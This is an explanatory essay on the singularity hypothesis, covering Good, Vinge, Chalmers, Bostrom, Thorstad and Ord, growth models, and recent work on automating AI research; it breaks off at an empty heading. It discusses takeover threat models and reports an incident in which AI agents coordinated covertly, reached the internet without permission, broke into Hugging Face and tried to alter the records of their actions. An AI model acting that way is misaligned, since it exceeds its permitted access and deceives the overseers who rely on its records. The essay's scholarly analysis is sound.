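# The Singularity Hypothesis and Its Critics: Intelligence Explosion Arguments and the Biological Record

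## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. On the usual account, this growth comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each system designs a better one in less time than its own design took, and this accelerating growth is called an intelligence explosion. The expected result is a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Supporters think the human future would then depend largely on such systems and on how people dealt with them.

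### Where the idea came from

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or stops having a meaningful value, as density does at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Von Neumann thought technology was changing life so fast that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form beyond a certain point. Eden, Moor and colleagues trace similar ideas much further back in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays. In the 1900s, the American writer Henry Adams measured progress by the amount of coal that society burned, drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line, and put the end of the curve at about 2025. Adams had in mind technology in general rather than machines more intelligent than people, and so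 did von Neumann, as far as Ulam's report shows.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), writing that people could set a good enough machine to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), where Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would design better machines than people could. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000.

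Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called this idea the "singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece and spread it with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he extrapolated long-term trends in computing and predicted the singularity for around 2045.

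Academic philosophers mostly ignored these ideas. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, regretted this neglect, suspected that the subject's speculative flavour was to blame, and rewrote Good's reasoning as an argument with numbered premises. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Brundage (2015) reviewed it and found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier literature.

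The word "singularity" has never had a settled meaning. Chalmers separates a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He places the core sense between them, as an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity. But he also described the transition as one long exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is closer to the loose sense than to Good's.

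### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives a more exact statement in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Following Eden and colleagues, he treats a singularity hypothesis as a claim that specifies a quantity, predicts that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and predicts that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

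Writers have proposed various quantities that might grow, such as the number of computations per second that a dollar buys and the total output of the economy. Thorstad, like Good, focuses on the general intelligence of artificial agents. In human psychology, the general intelligence factor, or *g*, is a statistical measure of how far people's performance on different mental tests rises and falls together. It is an open question whether machines or other animals have anything comparable. Thorstad accepts the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument. Chalmers shows that the hypothesis does not depend on it, because the mechanism requires only some capacity, perhaps programming ability, that grows as its possessors build successors.

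Intelligence in this sense is also different from speed. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind running very fast would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years' worth of dog thoughts. A machine that thinks like a person, only a million times faster, would be formidable, but he expects a better kind of mind to differ from ours more profoundly.

The supposed discontinuity is very large. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers whom Thorstad cites, set the minimum at a machine with between a hundred and a thousand times the human level of general intelligence. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. It is hard to say which threshold is higher, because nobody has a scale of intelligence that runs from mice to people and beyond. Under both proposals, machines would far surpass humans rather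 than merely match them. Supporters foresee consequences ranging from people living on as digital copies of themselves to human extinction.

Eden and colleagues describe the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson as accepting the acceleration but doubting the break. He regards acceleration as a law of nature, but considers a transition in the middle of this century no more significant, on a cosmic scale, than whatever comes after it.

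### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can mean several things, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer means. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows linearly gains the same amount every year (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6). If it grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32). The yearly gain then increases, but the percentage gain stays the same, at 100 per cent in this example.

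Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage gain rises as well. In the series 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 6, for example, the yearly gains are 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 per cent. Each value is 6 divided by the number of years left until year six, so the series grows without limit as year six approaches and has no finite value in year six itself, one year after the last figure. The first doubling takes three years, the second eighteen months and the third nine months. For the first four years, though, the hyperbolic series lags behind both of the others, so it would look unimpressive early on.

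The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and, later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described how computing might come to grow like this. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling, the designers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, although the two would reinforce each other.

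*Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), defines a "singularity" as an infinite change in a finite time and an "intelligence explosion" as a rapid rise to far beyond the human level. The laws of physics probably forbid a singularity in this sense, but they leave open how far an intelligence explosion could go. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

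Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce the increase in intelligence that supporters of the hypothesis envisage. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most models of an intelligence explosion are therefore hyperbolic. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

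The singularity hypothesis also requires fast growth in intelligence to continue. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, a pace that economists have modeled as exponential or even hyperbolic, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his co-workers published a curve on which it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad uses this case to argue that supporters of the hypothesis bear the burden of showing that fast growth will continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, and that pointing to fast growth today is not enough.

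### The growth claim and the power claim

The singularity hypothesis contains two claims. The growth claim is that machine intelligence would increase very fast and for long enough. The power claim is that much greater intelligence would bring decisive control over events. The claims need separate evidence because even unlimited growth in intelligence would not by itself give a machine control over anyone's future. Thorstad's quantity and its acceleration belong to the growth claim, while the discontinuity depends on both claims.

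Hutter distinguishes an "inward" explosion from an "outward" one. In the inward case, a society of software minds keeps rebuilding a fixed stock of matter into better computers. People watching from outside would soon lose track of what was going on, and Hutter suggests that the process might come to resemble a black hole seen from a safe distance, interesting but harmless to them. In the outward case, the software society converts ever more of the surrounding matter into computers. Outsiders would then have to compete with it for resources, and they would lose. In Hutter's account, therefore, greater intelligence threatens outsiders only if the software society expands.

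Chalmers also argues that people care about an intelligence explosion because they care about particular abilities, such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world. Most of these abilities do not amplify themselves. They would explode only to the extent that they correlate with an ability that does, and that correlation has to be shown for each one. For example, a machine could surpass every human mathematician and still be unable to win a war, if wars depend mostly on supplies and luck.

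The power claim could also be true even if the growth claim is false. Suppose that human engineers improve machines by the same modest step every decade and no explosion ever happens. After some centuries, the machines might still surpass people in intelligence as much as people surpass chimpanzees. If intelligence brings control, people would lose control in that world too, only later and with more warning. Vinge remarks that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. His comparison applies to such a gap in intelligence however slowly it opened.

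### Why biology enters the dispute

Electronic computers have existed for less than a century, and AI systems with broad abilities for only a few years, but animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years. Animals, including humans, are therefore the only long record of what intelligence does for its owner, and supporters of the hypothesis have drawn on that record from early on. Vinge thought the best analogy for the singularity was evolutionary. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines would open a further gap of the same kind. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse relies on the same intuition. If such comparisons support the hypothesis, the rest of the biological record is also relevant, including the parts that fit it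 less well.

Fitness is an organism's success in surviving and leaving offspring in a given environment. Eyes help a fish in a river, but in a dark cave they use energy without being useful, and several populations of cave fish have lost them. Whether intelligence raises fitness may likewise depend on where and how an animal lives.

Biologists cannot test the intelligence of extinct species, so they often work with brain size. Raw size is misleading because big animals tend to have big brains. An elephant's brain, for example, weighs about three times as much as a human's. Relative brain size corrects for this. One measure of it, the encephalisation quotient, is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size, so a value of 2 means a brain twice as heavy as expected. The quotient is a rough proxy for intelligence, but researchers can estimate it from fossil skulls.

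Lineage persistence is how long a species, or a larger group of related species, lasts before it dies out. Traits that increase fitness can reduce persistence. A trait may help individuals in every ordinary generation but leave their species more exposed to a rare catastrophe, for instance because the trait is associated with slow breeding.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. For example, anyone who builds an ocean-going ship starts from what earlier builders learned. This complicates the comparison between humans and other animals, since human dominance may owe a great deal to accumulated knowledge as well as to the individual brain.

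Critics of the hypothesis make two main objections. The first, to the growth claim, is that self-improvement would slow down, partly because research productivity, the progress that a fixed amount of research effort yields, tends to fall as the easier discoveries run out. The second, to the power claim, is that intelligence affects outcomes less than the hypothesis assumes.

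## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good needed only a few sentences to argue for an intelligence explosion. As numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
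5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step does not follow directly from the third, because a machine could be a better designer than people and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers responds that people designed the first machine, so a better designer could make something better than any machine that people can design, including itself. For the series to continue, each new machine then has to be a better designer than the last by a wide enough margin. The objection that self-improvement would slow down applies to this fourth step.

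Good (1962) had already sketched how people might reach the first step. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. On this view, most of the difficulty lies in reaching the human level, and going from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one adds comparatively little. Supporters of the hypothesis have since drawn a similar conclusion from the fast growth of the hominin brain.

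### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows far more time than most forecasts of a singularity. Each premise is also conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest could stop them.

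Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument depends on whether the result would be conscious, because Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

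The second premise depends on how people first reach AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain into a computer is not obviously extendible, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are, because engineers can usually improve a working program or learning algorithm. If brain copying did come first, many fast copies could still help find an extendible method.

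### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that system can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so can each of its successors. After 49 generations, the latest system would have more than a hundred times human intelligence, which Chalmers gives as an example of superintelligence. If each gain were instead half as large as the one before, at 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, the systems would never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than humans.

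Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing people. Alan Turing and an average human differ little in design ability on any scale that also includes mice, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of comparable importance. If differences of this size matter so much, a 10 per cent gain might well lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent. Chalmers also thinks that human brains are far from the physical limit. He doubts that designers would get stuck at a point where no small change improves the design, because designs can vary in so many directions and because designers, unlike evolution, can leap to a promising design some distance away.

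The Turing comparison illustrates the relationship but does not measure it. Turing was one exceptional person who built on mathematics and engineering that other people had developed, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of his own intelligence. It is also weak evidence about whether the relationship would hold among systems far more intelligent than Turing. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. But for his argument, it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one type of system, over the number of generations it takes to get from the human level to superintelligence, rather than for all possible minds.

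The argument also assumes that intelligence, or some ability that can stand in for it, can be compared across very different systems. Evidence on whether animals have a single general intelligence bears on this assumption.

Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build the AI systems that could lead to one, or those systems might decide not to build successors. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, their consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

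### Bostrom's equation

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each gain and leaves open how long each gain takes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom brings in time with a short equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. It comes from the developers and the wider world, and some may come from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. If the system adds its own growing effort while recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes roughly exponential. If recalcitrance falls as well, growth can become hyperbolic.

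The figures that Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model, with a first doubling in 7.5 months and infinity at 18, do not match a plain hyperbola, which would take 9 months to double. They do fit a version of the equation with the following assumptions:

- Outside developers supply constant effort, which would double the system's intelligence every 18 months if they worked alone.
- The system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, and at the start it contributes exactly as much as the developers do.
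- Recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by a given amount.

In symbols, dI/dt = I(c + I)/k, where I is the system's intelligence, c is the outside effort and k is a constant that sets the pace. If I and c both start at 1, k is about 26 months. Because of the developers' contribution, the first doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 9.

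The third assumption matters most. If growth started at the same speed but recalcitrance stayed constant, the system would be three times as intelligent after 18 months as at the start, rather than infinitely intelligent. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, the system's intelligence would only a little more than double. The machine improves itself in all three versions, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. The outcome depends on whether improvement gets easier or harder along the way. The best available evidence about that is research productivity, which the next objection relies on.

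### A toy model

A simpler equation shows how sensitive the result is. Let A be a system's ability, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If p is 1, doubling a system's ability doubles its rate of progress. If p is below 1, the rate less than doubles, and if p is above 1, it more than doubles. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, so all three systems start out improving at the same rate.

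| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The first system would need about 61 years to become a thousand times as able as at the start, the second about seven, and the third less than two. After one year, however, the three are still close together, and an observer with imprecise measurements could easily mistake one for another. If p is even slightly above 1, the curve eventually reaches infinity. At p = 1.1, it does so after ten years.

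Hardly anyone expects a real system's ability to become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that equations like this one make such growth look easier than it is. They treat improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds, because a system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If generation time has a minimum, however short, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and ability stays finite no matter how much each round adds. Ability could become infinite in a finite time only if rounds shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. Rewriting the software tools around a model may take seconds, but better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's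 chip-printing technology might take decades.

This leaves many possible growth paths that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. Ord describes a system that improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would keep rising, but ability would never become infinite. He suggests that an explosion might begin at the exponential pace of human research and speed up as machines took over the work and shortened each round of improvement. It would then settle into a much faster exponential, at machine speed, and finally level off at some limit. Such a path would satisfy the growth claim, which does not require infinity, if the limit were far enough above the human level.

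Ord also points out that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Chalmers recognises the same difficulty and restricts his argument to measures that agree reasonably well with an intuitive idea of intelligence.

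### Automated AI research

Good imagined that the explosion would start with a machine that surpassed people at everything. In current versions of the argument, a system that could do AI research would be enough to start it, even if the system were poor at everything else. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that once AI systems can automate the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new models, a runaway feedback loop could follow without any additional computer chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates this software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. The software loop is potentially the fastest, because a company can deploy an improved program almost immediately but needs years to build a chip factory.

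Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Eth, Davidson and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the proposed mechanism, better AI systems act as a larger, faster and more skilled research workforce, which produces better AI systems. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since engineers use computers to design better computer chips, but AI would do more of the work itself. As AI systems replace people in a growing share of research tasks, each advance in software speeds up more of the work on the next one.

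AI systems could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems with the skills of top researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do. It also measures the workforce by how much text it produces, which is a poor guide to how much it would discover.

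Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had only a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked ten times more slowly, which suggests that more researchers might speed it up. They then model what happens after full automation, using the same equation as the toy model above. From historical estimates of research returns, which have wide margins of error, they derive an exponent of about 1.39. The efficiency with which developers train AI systems currently doubles every 4.5 months through better software alone. With this exponent, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

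This calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. If the equation continued to hold, it would reach infinity about two months later. Chan and colleagues say it must break down before then, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can work only so fast. In models of this kind, A usually stands for efficiency, so growth in A means a company can run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. Ord therefore describes the result as an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A million average physicists might not be able to do the work of one Einstein. Ord still regards such models as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

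Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could stop the loop:

- **Diminishing returns:** Later discoveries may need more research effort than earlier ones. On the central historical estimates, a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to make up for this.
- **Computing power and data:** Experiments use chips, and testing ideas for larger models may require larger experiments. Researchers might avoid this by learning to predict results from small experiments, but it is unclear whether they can.
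- **Tasks that are hard to automate:** A few remaining human tasks could hold up everything else. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation could overcome this, but nobody has good data on which tasks would remain.
- **Slow processes:** Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from the beginning, though perhaps only up to a point.

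The objection that self-improvement would slow down rests largely on these frictions. Data support the reply on diminishing returns, but the other replies rest mostly on theory or on workarounds that might not be enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in some cases indirect.

Automation is well under way. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent within a few months in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of the longest tasks that AI systems can usually complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If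 the trend continues, AI systems could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. But Ord notes that METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so this forecast extends well beyond anything METR has measured.

Supporters mostly agree on the direction of progress but disagree more about the date. Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also one of Chan's co-authors, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two ways to read the present situation. Some observers see the first stages of Good's loop, while others see ordinary tools like spreadsheets, which made accountants faster without starting such a loop. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity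 gains so far are too small to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to the level needed.

### From intelligence to power

The claim that machines smarter than humans would take control needs its own argument, but supporters of the hypothesis assumed it from early on. Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that in 1951 Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

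One way to connect intelligence with the ability to achieve goals is by definition. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's account of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, meaning an agent's capacity to shape the world efficiently, across many domains, according to its preferences. A machine that far exceeded people at this would, almost by definition, be better at getting what it wanted. But the definition does not settle whether a system that became extremely good at AI research would also become good at persuasion, strategy and engineering.

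Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence* makes the case from human history. Yudkowsky argues that guns, money and charm, which people often cite to show that intelligence is overrated, all come from minds. Humans invented guns, mice do not use money, and social skill resides in the brain just as mathematical skill does. He compares humans with other animals, because intelligence looks like a minor advantage when the comparison is between a professor and a shopkeeper, who both have human brains. An observer who saw early humans, without claws or armour, would have had little reason to predict that their descendants would build cities and travel to the Moon.

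Bostrom compares humans with gorillas. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but the survival of gorillas now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. People did not get into this position by setting out to defeat gorillas. They cleared forests for farmland and hunted for meat, and some of them later decided to protect the animals that remained. Gorillas could not have negotiated, retaliated or even understood what was happening. As an argument about machines, the comparison has three steps:

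1. Humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would exceed humans in the same respect, and by at least as much.
3. The same cause would have the same effect, so the fate of humans would depend on the superintelligence.

Each step is open to a different challenge. The first fails if human dominance comes mainly from cumulative culture, because a single human raised alone in a forest could not dominate gorillas. The second assumes that intelligence is a quantity, that humans have more of it than gorillas, and that machines could have more of it than humans. The third assumes that intelligence does not reach a limit on what it can achieve between the human level and the machine's. The objection that intelligence is overrated draws on all three challenges, and evidence from the animal record bears on each.

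Bostrom also describes how a superintelligence might turn ability into control. It could be far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money, and it could use any of these skills to acquire what it lacked at first. For example, it could earn money and pay people to do physical work. If its lead became large enough, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.

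Speed and numbers add to the argument. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner imagines a civilisation of billions of superintelligent systems. He expects them to solve robotics, make dramatic advances in other sciences within years and give their owner a decisive military advantage. They would therefore not be limited to today's weapons. This part of the case depends on the growth claim, because a slow rise would give rivals time to catch up.

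Chan and colleagues make a similar argument about human institutions. Checks on power, whether between states or between branches of a government, work only as long as nobody can think and act vastly better than everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. It could also reduce the human cooperation needed to seize power, by providing automated officials and soldiers. The state or company that owned the machines might hold this power at first, but keeping it would depend on being able to control the machines.

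Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to alter the records of what they had done. This supports part of Bostrom's account, since the agents obtained access and information that nobody had given them. It is weaker evidence for decisive control, because everything happened on computer networks, where software has the greatest advantage, and the agents neither controlled nor needed anything in the physical world.

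Power on this scale need not be bad for people. Good opened his best-known paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1959 he had expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, and thought this could lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled those problems. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Both outcomes presuppose the power claim, because a machine would need decisive influence to bring about either one.

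Chan and colleagues concede that the step from intelligence to power could be slow. AI systems may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, which would give societies time to respond. Even generally superhuman systems might have to wait for experiments, special materials and official approval. Rivals might also acquire similar systems before any leader could use its advantage. A supporter can reply that gorillas would have overestimated such obstacles too, because they had no idea what tools and institutions were possible. This reply has some force, but it applies equally to any obstacle, so it cannot show that a particular one can be overcome.

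## The objection that self-improvement would slow down

Critics of the growth claim can accept that AI systems will do AI research, and even do it better than people, but they doubt that the pace of improvement would keep rising over many rounds. Thorstad gives five reasons. One, that ideas get harder to find, also appears in economic models of research, where it leads to a condition that researchers can test with data from AI companies.

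### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first places the burden of proof on supporters of the hypothesis. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it, and he counts predictions of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence as extraordinary. Supporters must therefore show more than that such growth is physically possible. How much more depends on the version of the hypothesis. Chalmers, who allows decades for the last step to superintelligence, has less to prove than Bostrom, who thinks a rise within years, months or even days is highly likely.

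The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-workers found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and capital into research.

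Artificial researchers might escape part of this problem. Human scientists have to learn a growing body of earlier results before they can add to it, and machines can handle large amounts of knowledge more easily. But Thorstad argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. Even if research productivity fell by just 5 per cent in each of the 49 generations in Chalmers's example, only about 8 per cent of it would remain at the end.

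Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers made nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous and could not speed up the rest, the whole algorithm would run only ten times faster. Self-improvement might depend on many slow steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating energy. The objection is stronger against an explosion that needs new hardware than against one that runs on existing chips, although software research needs computing power too.

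Physical limits are a related obstacle. The transistors in leading chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are harder to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Limits like these suggest that progress would pause while engineers looked for a way around each one, but they do not show that growth would end near the human level.

Thorstad's last reason is that performance tends to rise only linearly when computing power rises exponentially. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.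 The argument is weaker than it looks because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Thorstad invites opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is now a candidate, but whether it measures intelligence is debatable.

### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

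Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Critics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later.

He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. The example would then work only if Turing's machines were good designers, and it is not obvious that they could design anything. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person would also have to be small, but Turing's achievements suggest that it was large.

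Bostrom offers several reasons to expect that recalcitrance, the effort a given improvement requires, would stay low. For example, if the first human-level AI were a digital copy of a brain, programmers might quickly find ways to simplify it and make it run faster. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason to think such gains would continue to superintelligence. Bostrom himself concedes that improvements to brain copies might soon have diminishing returns.

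### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion, because AI systems would also supply more and more research effort. The outcome depends on which changes faster. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. In a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth rate of A is

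(dA/dt) / A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, and the exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A doubles, the growth rate from a fixed amount of effort falls by a factor of 2^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of one another's work, because doubling their number then produces less than twice the progress.

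Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

(dA/dt) / A = k × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate keeps falling. The condition r > 1 is the same as p > 1 in the toy model, since p = 1 + λ − β.

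For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7 per cent. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent.

We can estimate r from history. When A grows at a steady rate, the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, and r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. By this measure, the semiconductor figures are less discouraging for supporters of the hypothesis. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times under Moore's law. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace held steady, so effort rose eighteen-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, well above 1.

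Chip progress did not explode, because people did the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is therefore good evidence that ideas got harder to find, but it does not show that progress would slow down if the technology supplied its own researchers.

### Estimates for AI research

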